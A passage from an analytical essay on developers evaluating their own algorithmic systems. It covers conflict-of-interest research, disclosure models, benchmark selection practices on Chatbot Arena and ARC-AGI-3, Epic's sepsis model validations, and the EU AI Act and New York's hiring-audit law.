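The gap of eight percentage points is modest, and without a neutral group we cannot tell how much of it came from leniency towards the company and how much from extra caution on the investor's behalf. On the other hand, no real client was involved, and the auditors did not have to justify their answers. They also had reasons to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing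 justice.

Two laboratory experiments in the same paper did have a neutral benchmark. In the first, 112 paid volunteers worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They all read the same information about a company that eight professors of accounting and finance had valued at $14 million. The advisers first made recommendations to their clients, then each gave the experimenter a private valuation. The experimenter told them to be as impartial as possible and offered a bonus for coming within $3 million of the professors' valuation. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' valuation.

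Moore and colleagues also gave some advisers a flat fee, some a share of the client's gain, and some the prospect of more work from the client. The private valuations did not differ significantly between these groups, and a flat fee did not prevent the tilt. But with 56 advisers spread over three pay schemes and two sides, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of pay.

In the second laboratory experiment, every adviser earned a flat $9, and some never met their clients. The two sides were still about $5 million apart. Fifty-seven percent of the advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25% were.

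These volunteers were mostly in their early twenties and faced no penalty for a bad valuation. They had also just argued for one side, so some may have kept to that position only to appear consistent. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly.

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, a study by Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, avoids several of these weaknesses. The researchers offered experienced psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on assessing sexual offenders. In exchange, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. Weeks later, they met a real attorney and scored offenders on two standard instruments for estimating the risk of reoffending. All 108 experts scored the same four files, but the researchers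 had led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap between the two sides was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means the average expert on the prosecution side scored an offender higher than about 80% of the experts on the defence side did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert showed the effect. Its other account of the study, *Predicting Sexual Crime*, adds that the effect was much larger on the more subjective of the two instruments. That fits Thompson's point about discretion, since an interest can affect scores more when the rules leave more to the scorer's judgment.

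In real trials, lawyers can also pick experts who already lean their way. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that they ruled this out by assigning experts to sides at random, so the difference must have arisen after the experts were hired. Follow-up surveys suggested that the experts knew about such allegiance in general but often had a "blind spot" about their own.

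Selection probably adds to the effect outside the experiment. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Most (140) would take capital cases from either side or from the court. Eighteen would refuse only the prosecution, while nobody would refuse only the defence, and these 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the rest. A developer that hires its own evaluator could benefit both from choosing someone sympathetic and from the allegiance that grows once the work begins.

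In research on drugs and medical devices, studies sponsored by manufacturers report favourable results more often than studies funded in other ways. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, pooled evidence from 75 papers that compared the two. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, so if 50 in 100 other studies reported this, about 63 in 100 sponsored ones would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The review found only four papers on harms and could not establish a difference.

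This evidence is observational, and the gap could arise without bias if companies pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success. That could explain the better results, but not why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies. A better drug should improve both the results and the conclusions. Only six papers contributed to that comparison, so it is suggestive at best.

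The reviewers also applied the standard checks for bias in study methods and did not find that sponsored studies were worse. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). According to TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for open reporting of medical trials, the reviewers suggested that sponsors can influence outcomes by how they frame the questions and by reporting selectively. A well-run trial can still compare a new drug with a weak alternative.

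Auditors, psychologists and drug companies are not software developers, so this evidence is only indirect for algorithmic systems. Comparisons between AI developers' figures and outsiders' figures are more direct evidence. But the same bias appears in randomized experiments and in the published record of a large industry. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors also reported more accurately once factories no longer chose and paid them. The third premise is well supported as a claim about tendencies, but it does not show that any particular developer's figure is wrong.

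### Whether readers can correct for the tilt

Bias in a vendor's reported score does harm when buyers don't know its size. If every vendor's score were exactly ten points too high, buyers could subtract ten and lose nothing. But if a reported score of 80 could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points too high, buyers know only that the true score is between 60 and 80.

Economists have argued that buyers can still work out the truth, at least when firms can withhold results but cannot lie about them. Suppose that each firm knows the quality of its product, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and can publish it at no cost or stay silent. If all firms stayed silent, buyers would assume a quality of 50, so any firm above 50 would gain by publishing. Silence would then mean a quality between 0 and 50, so buyers would assume 25, and every firm above 25 would publish. The assumed quality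 of a silent firm would fall to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on towards zero, until practically every firm had published.

This is the unravelling argument, which Sanford Grossman and Milgrom both published in 1981, Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Smith gives a short proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Buyers value a silent firm at the average quality of all silent firms, and a firm stays silent only if its own quality is no higher than that value. This means no silent firm can be better than the average silent firm, which is impossible if their quality varies. So only the very worst firms stay silent. If the argument held in practice, a buyer would not need an independent tester to uncover bad results, because silence would reveal them.

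The argument that firms will voluntarily disclose their results depends on strong assumptions. One, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes, is that laws against fraud are strong enough to keep sellers truthful. Another is that buyers know the firm has a result to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the second assumption to explain why managers withhold even information that would not help their competitors.

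Take the same scale from 0 to 100, but suppose that only half of firms have a test result and that buyers cannot tell which half. Firms with results above some cut-off *T* publish, and the rest stay silent. Out of 1,000 firms:

- 500 have no result. They stay silent, and their average quality is 50.
- 5*T* firms have a result below *T*. They also stay silent, and their average quality is *T*/2.

Buyers value a silent firm at the average of these two groups:

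V = (500 × 50 + 5T × T/2) / (500 + 5T)

A firm at the cut-off does equally well whether it publishes or stays silent, so V = T. Substituting and simplifying gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, so T ≈ 41.4.

About 207 of the 1,000 firms hide a bad result, and another 500 have no result to hide. Buyers cannot tell these two groups apart, so they treat every silent firm as if its quality were 41. That is correct on average, but the firms hiding a result have an average quality of roughly 21, and the others average 50. A buyer who ignored the silent firms altogether would do worse. The published results average 71, although the average product scores 50.

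Firms find it harder to hide a result as buyers grow more confident that one exists. If 90% of firms have a result, the same calculation gives a cut-off of 24, and if 99% do, it gives 9. A public register of tests, with entries made before anyone knows the results, would therefore limit what firms could hide even if it did not require them to publish.

Unexplained gaps in an evaluation of an algorithm create the same uncertainty. DWP explained why its assessment of the advances model had no results for race. Without that explanation, a reader could not have known whether DWP lacked the results or had left them out because they were unwelcome.

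Publishing can also hurt a firm, for instance because competitors learn something from the result. If the harm is equivalent to losing 10 points of quality, the condition in Smith becomes T − 10 = T/2, and firms below 20 stay silent even though everyone knows that they have a result. Silence does not always indicate a poor result, however. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study in which restaurants with the very best hygiene ratings did not display them, while those with somewhat lower ratings did, to stand out from worse competitors.

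Another difficulty is that each firm in these models has a single number to publish or withhold, whereas the vendor of the fraud tool had several true figures to choose from. A buyer who saw only the tool's 90% accuracy would have to guess which other figures the vendor had calculated and why it preferred this one. That is much harder than interpreting a firm's decision to publish or withhold a single number.

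Disclosing a conflict of interest helps readers less than one might expect. Robertson, a law professor, tested such disclosures on laypeople and found that disclosure may hurt them in most situations where the conflicted adviser was not biased. It did improve their performance when they could also consult an unbiased adviser. Disclosing a developer's conflict of interest is thus more useful when readers can compare the developer's figure with one produced by someone else.

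The fourth premise should therefore say that readers can often make a rough correction for a whole class of figures, but seldom for a particular figure. A doctor who knows the Cochrane result can trust all sponsored trials a little less, but this is unfair to careful sponsors and doesn't identify which trial went wrong.

### What self-measurement needs in order to work

Defenders of self-measurement point to the developer's knowledge of its own system. In some cases nobody else could do the work. Thompson, for example, concedes that the discoverer and patent holder of a new treatment may have to help design its trial for the results to be scientifically valid.

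An interested party with better information can measure more accurately than an independent evaluator. Suppose that 30% of a tool's flags are right, and that the vendor, which has thousands of cases but is slightly optimistic, reports 35%. An honest outsider who can examine only 40 flags could get anything from about 16% to 44% by chance alone, so the vendor's figure may well be closer to the truth. The argument against self-measurement therefore holds only where there is an independent evaluator with comparable access and skill.

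But this reply justifies relying on the developer's figure only if the developer's knowledge reaches the reader. In comments to NTIA, a software trade association and an insurers' association warned that requiring companies to publish internal assessments would make them examine themselves less thoroughly. Both associations represent companies that such a rule might bind, but the worry is reasonable, since engineers may write more freely about faults when only colleagues will read what they write. If so, outsiders never see the most candid internal tests, which therefore cannot serve as evidence for the public. Those tests are still valuable for finding and fixing faults. The developer benefits from accurate results when using them this way, so the first premise of the argument mostly doesn't apply, unless the team is under pressure to release on a fixed date.

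A developer also has the advantage of testing early, while the system is still easy to change and before anyone gets hurt. Early testing helps if the developer acts on the results and somebody later repeats the measurement on real cases. A dated record of the planned test also helps, because it lets an outsider see whether the measure or the threshold changed after the results came in. The developer has this head start partly because it decides when outsiders get access. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of companies giving outside evaluators very little time to finish their work.

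The threat of lawsuits and lost customers will deter a developer from publishing misleading figures only if someone can discover that the figures are wrong and the penalty is large compared with the gain. The invented city pays €150,000 a year for its licence. If a misleading pilot had a 5% chance of being exposed, the penalty would have to exceed €3 million to outweigh a single year's fee.

Even a penalty of that size deters only people who know they are shading the figures. Moore and colleagues argue that legal penalties do little about a bias that people cannot see in themselves, particularly when the client is present and a lawsuit is remote and unlikely. They also doubt that the pressures on a professional would happen to cancel out and leave an unbiased judgement. Legal liability still discourages outright fraud, and it gives a company a reason to set up procedures that catch unintended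 bias, such as having a separate team interpret the results.

Reputation gives a supplier reason to be honest about quality only if customers notice when quality is poor. Car dealers who buy useless leads find out within weeks and stop buying, so suppliers of leads have that reason. The health systems that ranked patients by predicted cost had no such signal, because the software predicted cost well and the patients it ranked too low were not the customers. The manufacturer's reputation could give it a reason to act only after outside researchers had shown it the problem.

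## How the choice of test produces a favourable figure

A developer can count every result correctly and still publish a score that overstates how well its system performs, because the developer usually decides which test to run. It picks the version of the system, the measure, the comparison, the cases, the test conditions and the results to publish. Each choice may have a sound reason, but readers seldom learn what the alternatives would have shown.

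### Testing many versions and showing one

The website Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site estimates a strength π for every model, assuming that model A beats model B with probability π_A/(π_A + π_B), and converts the strengths into points. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

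A company could test several private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, keep the one that scored best and withdraw the others without publishing their scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined the site's record from January 2024 to April 2025, using data on 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 providers. They also sampled live contests between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models under code names. They found that Meta had 27 private variants on the site in March alone, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

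To measure the benefit of this option, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the site's operators that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

The gap between the identical copies can only be luck, since different visitors asked different questions. Suppose a company submits *N* equally good variants, and each score equals the true value plus random noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. If the company publishes the score of a variant picked at random, the error averages zero. If it publishes the highest score, the average error is

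E[best score] − true value = c(N) × s

where c(N) is the average of the largest of *N* draws from a standard bell curve.

| Variants tested | c(N) | Average excess if s = 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

The highest-scoring of the 27 variants scores about 2*s* above its true score, even though no variant is better than any other. A 20-point lead means winning only 53% of contests, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

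The size of *s* matters a good deal. Singh and colleagues report margins of roughly 20 points either side of the scores for their identical copies. If those are the usual 95% margins, *s* is about 10. Arena, which operates the site, puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies an *s* of about 5 and a gain of 10 points from 27 variants. The simulation by Singh and colleagues gives a far larger gain, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 50 points for 20 variants in the text and about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box.

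The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reasonably objects that the simulation mixes luck in the voting with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model.

If the variants' true quality and the test noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will score about 28 points above the average variant. About 14 of those points are real improvement, which customers get if the company releases that variant. Only the other 14, which are luck, are misleading.

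Picking the best variant is legitimate if the company releases that variant and bases the published score on votes that weren't used to pick it. The company should also say how many variants it tried. Arena correctly points out that votes cast after a release dilute the early luck. If luck had added 20 points to a variant's score after 3,000 votes, the excess would fall to about 10 points by 6,000 votes and 2 by 30,000. But a launch gets most of its publicity in the first days. Arena has said that if a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, it will mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes come in. A company that tests exactly ten would avoid the label, although the best of ten still carries an average excess of 1.5*s*.

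The researchers also have a stake, which they disclose. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors work at Cohere, which builds models that compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in few contests. Arena disputes that it favoured anyone. It says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Willison, a software blogger, was disappointed that the operators' first reply did not address the hidden scores. Those scores would also have shown how good each company is at building models in general.

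Fresh votes can't correct for a model variant built to please the voters. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Maverick model reached second place in April 2025 with a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get. Accounts of Meta's response conflict. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Meta admitted promoting scores from a different version. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, writes that Meta denied boosting its scores this way, but that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

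Singh and colleagues tested how much training on Arena data might help. They trained three copies of a small model, drawing 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena contests. On 500 difficult requests collected from the site, the copies beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). Arena objects that another model, not human voters, judged the 500 requests, so the result may not apply to the leaderboard. Still, it suggests that a company with more of this data could rise in the rankings without improving its model much at other tasks. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30%.

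### Deciding what counts as a correct prediction

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds hospitals' patient records, supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The model's fact sheet gave an accuracy of 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. These figures are areas under the curve (AUC), which measure the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing would give 50%.

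In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) includes Epic's reply. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. A low threshold may explain some of the needless alerts, but not the AUC of 0.63, because an AUC covers every possible threshold. Tuning might have raised the AUC. Epic also said that the model would probably have caught 183 patients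 whom staff might otherwise have missed. This seems to be the same result that the researchers had reported as only 7% of sepsis patients, since 183 is about 7% of the sepsis cases in the study.

Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by relying on the order without giving the doctor new information.

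Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis. The company reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Outside researchers followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). On this measure the developer's figure held up, and the new version beat the old one at every site.

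The model's measured accuracy depends on whether the test counts hospital visits or individual scores. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. When the test counts visits, the model succeeds if a patient's score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins. When the researchers judged every score separately, over the whole hospital stay, the AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. A nurse deciding whether to act on an alert needs the figure for individual scores, while a hospital drawing up a list of patients to watch may care more about the figure for visits.

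### Leaving out the difficult cases

The 2026 sepsis study also shows how the choice of population affects a result, even when outsiders run the test. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a routine blood count is not yet back, because those scores are unstable. The researchers followed this advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

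The researchers then set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases. In Michigan, where 30% of cases had been excluded, that is at most 42% of all patients with sepsis (0.6 × 0.7). At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, where 10% had been excluded, it is 54%. The exclusion has a good technical reason, and Wong and colleagues report it openly. But a hospital that reads only the 60% figure would expect the model to catch many more patients than it does.

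### Setting the test conditions and the comparison

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A model's score depends on how efficiently it solves them compared with people. The model plays through software called a harness, which shows it the game and manages its memory. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, built a standard harness that treats every company's models alike. This harness discards a model's private reasoning after each move and drops the oldest part of the record when the record grows too long, though the model can keep short notes.

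In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on this setup. The result puzzled the company because the model had solved long-standing mathematics problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on two features that the company uses in its own products. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that settings which favour no provider keep the comparison fair.

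ARC Prize then tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. The model scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one adapted to use OpenAI's features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the adapted harness, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. In November 2026, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

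Both figures are public and correct. The 100% is more useful to a business that will run the model with OpenAI's memory features, and the 70.3% to someone comparing models from different companies on the same minimal harness. OpenAI has a good case that this standard harness understates the performance its customers get.

Even so, OpenAI's account shows how honest corrections can bias a set of results. Its researchers looked for a fault because the score seemed too low. A developer has less reason to investigate a score that seems too high. Suppose a company runs ten tests, of which five understate its model's performance by 10 points and five overstate it by 10, so the average is right. If the company fixes only the five that understate performance, every correction is justified, but the average is now 5 points too high.

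A change of setup can also distort a comparison between models. After Astra's launch, the figures that spread were 99.9% for the new model and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a rise of 92 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first figure came from the adapted harness and the second from the standard one, and admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the standard harness, the new model scored 62.7%, a rise of 55 points, which is still very large. ARC Prize, which has no model to sell, has promised to label both kinds of result on its leaderboard. However, the overview table in its *Results* gives one score per model, so readers can still make the faulty comparison, because GPT-5.6's 7.78% appears in the same column as 99.95% for GPT-6 and 100.00% for GPT-6.2.

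### Choosing which results to publish

The choice of test is unusually visible in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, because an internet archive saved copies of the page as it changed. Forlini compared the copies.

| Figure | First copy | Later that day | When Forlini wrote, a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
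| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, advanced mathematics | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, advanced mathematics | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Several score changes briefly made Astra look better or its rivals look worse, but others did the opposite, such as those that raised two Anthropic models' results on a health test. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version and setup. It said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of available performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, did not find last-minute changes surprising, but he wants companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score.

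Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to raise a score. They also noted that OpenAI's technical document on Astra does not give the number of questions in its hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether 2% and 4.2% differ by more than chance. On 500 questions, for example, the two rates would be 10 wrong answers and 21.

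A disclaimer on OpenAI's page reads "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", meaning that the company reports the best result from several reasoning settings. This is the same best-of-*N* selection as on Chatbot Arena. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings on the adapted harness, and the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, with an average of 98.3%. The highest score came from the third-strongest setting, so luck may have played some part. The gap between the maximum and the average is small here because all six scores are close to 100%. It could be much larger on a noisier test, and a customer who uses a single setting would not get the advertised maximum.

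### When outsiders measure again

One check on these choices is to compare a developer's figure with an outsider's, as happened with FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Fortune (2025) then reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch AI to keep this quiet until o3 was announced. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

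These percentages are now only of historical interest, since OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark's hardest tier. The funding gave OpenAI a conflict of interest, but this does not explain the gap by itself, and it is still unclear how much OpenAI's interest in a high score contributed. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better software around the model, and the two organisations had tested different sets of problems.

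| System and test | Developer's figure | Outsider's figure | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, first version (AUC) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | Definition of sepsis, hospitals, tuning |
| Epic sepsis model, second version (AUC) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | Hospitals |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Just over 25% | About 10% | Problems, and possibly software and computing power |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness | 99.99% | 99.9% | Very little |

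Two of the four comparisons show no meaningful shortfall. The four together can't show how common shortfalls are, because journalists and researchers are more likely to write about a developer's figure when it looks wrong. Estimating that would require a large set of systems chosen before anyone knew the results.

Outside figures vary as well. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC of Epic's first model in independent tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. Michigan's 0.63 was therefore one result among several, and another hospital could have found that the fact sheet was right. An outsider may also understate a system's performance because they don't know the system well, or may be a competitor, as Cohere was.

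Repeating the developer's test exactly would remove the differences in data and settings, but it would also hide most of the effect of the developer's interest in a good result. If that interest mainly affects the choice of test, an outsider who copies every choice will get the same favourable figure. ARC Prize's 99.9% figure confirms that Astra earned its score on the adapted harness, but doesn't show whether that was the right harness to use.

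A more informative approach would be to have the developer and an outsider each design a test of the same system for the same purpose, and to record both designs before either side sees a result. One pair of tests would prove little, since two careful teams can differ for innocent reasons. But innocent differences should favour the developer only about half the time. If the developer's design gave the higher score in 18 of 20 pairs, chance would be a poor explanation. The developers might be choosing tests that suited them, or they might know better how to get good work out of their own systems.

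## How law divides the work: self-certification, required audits and government testing

A legislature that does not want to let the developer choose the test has three main options. Under self-certification, the developer tests its own system against requirements written by someone else, and officials can ask to see the documentation. Under a required audit, the developer or deployer must bring in an outsider, who measures what the law prescribes and reports to the company, a regulator or the public. Under government testing, officials choose the tests, run them and usually share the detailed results only with the developer and other officials.

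The arrangements also differ in the power to act on a bad result. A regulator can order a self-certified product off the market. An auditor can only report, and government testers who work by agreement with a developer can only advise it. Every arrangement also depends on whether anyone has to evaluate the system at all, a decision that comes before the nine in the example of the city's fraud tool. New York City left that decision largely to employers, which made much of its law on hiring software ineffective.

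### Self-certification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit, policing and public benefits. Before selling such a system, the developer must show through a conformity assessment that it meets these requirements. Article 43 of the Act sets the rules on who carries out the assessment.

For seven of the eight areas on the Act's main list, the developer alone certifies that its system complies. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and puts the system on the market. If the invented city's fraud tool counts as a system for deciding on public benefits, as seems likely, its vendor would certify it.

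The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. A developer may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national government. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place. AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, is assessed under those laws, often with a notified body involved.

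The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new act of parliament. It must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

Nobody can judge yet how well it works, because the EU has postponed the duties. They were due to apply to the eight listed areas from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The main reason, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, was that the technical standards weren't ready.

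The delay also widens an exemption for older systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system already on the market before the new date has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it. A hiring tool sold in November 2027 and never substantially modified could therefore stay exempt indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified, so the city's fraud tool would be exempt until then at most.

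A developer can also decide for itself that its system is not high-risk despite being in a listed area, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed ending the requirement to register such systems in the EU's public database. Cooley reports that Parliament and the member states refused and kept a simplified form of registration. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, still requires developers to document their reasoning before sale. National authorities can ask for that document and check it.

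### Who writes the standards

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and makes the developer state the level in the instructions for use. It does not specify how accurate a tool that sorts job applications must be. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail.

The European Commission described this process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, and two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft it in a joint committee of experts appointed by national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials observe the committee but cannot vote. The Commission checks the finished draft against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A developer who follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. In biometrics, following the standards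 also lets a developer assess its own system instead of using a notified body.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had complained that a few large companies dominate the committee and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. The Commission replied that it doesn't know either, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It pointed to an internal questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak reassurance, because "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and a head count doesn't show who does the drafting. The Commission argued more convincingly that the work needs people who know how these systems are built, most of whom work in industry.

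The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration by the Commission. The public still has no list of the experts' employers.

The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written for the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect on 14 October 2026. The standard covers how a developer organises its quality management. A company could follow it and still sell a hiring tool that ranks people badly, so the standards on accuracy, data and human oversight will matter more to the people being ranked.

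### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have the tool independently audited every year, post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex, each race and each combination of the two that the tool advances or scores above the median. A group's "impact ratio" is its share divided by the share of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the women's ratio is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with this law, although other laws against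 discrimination still apply.

The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight is therefore not covered, even if a competitor using the same software with a slightly different procedure is. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to tell anyone what it decided.

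In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students acting as job seekers searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

Outsiders can't tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use such a tool, or may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Others may still be looking for an auditor, may have posted the report where it is hard to find on their website, or may have an audit that they prefer not to show. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which they can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Similarly, in Dye's model of disclosure, firms with bad results can hide among firms that have no results.

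Employers with poor results also have a reason not to publish them. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. No federal rule protects an employer that publishes a poor result to meet the city's requirement.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had posted one. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the old figures disappeared.

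Employers do not seem to have posted only good results, since 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the ratios in an earlier, smaller set of reports were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a report can contain dozens of ratios, and the 53% figure includes any audit with even one ratio below 0.8.

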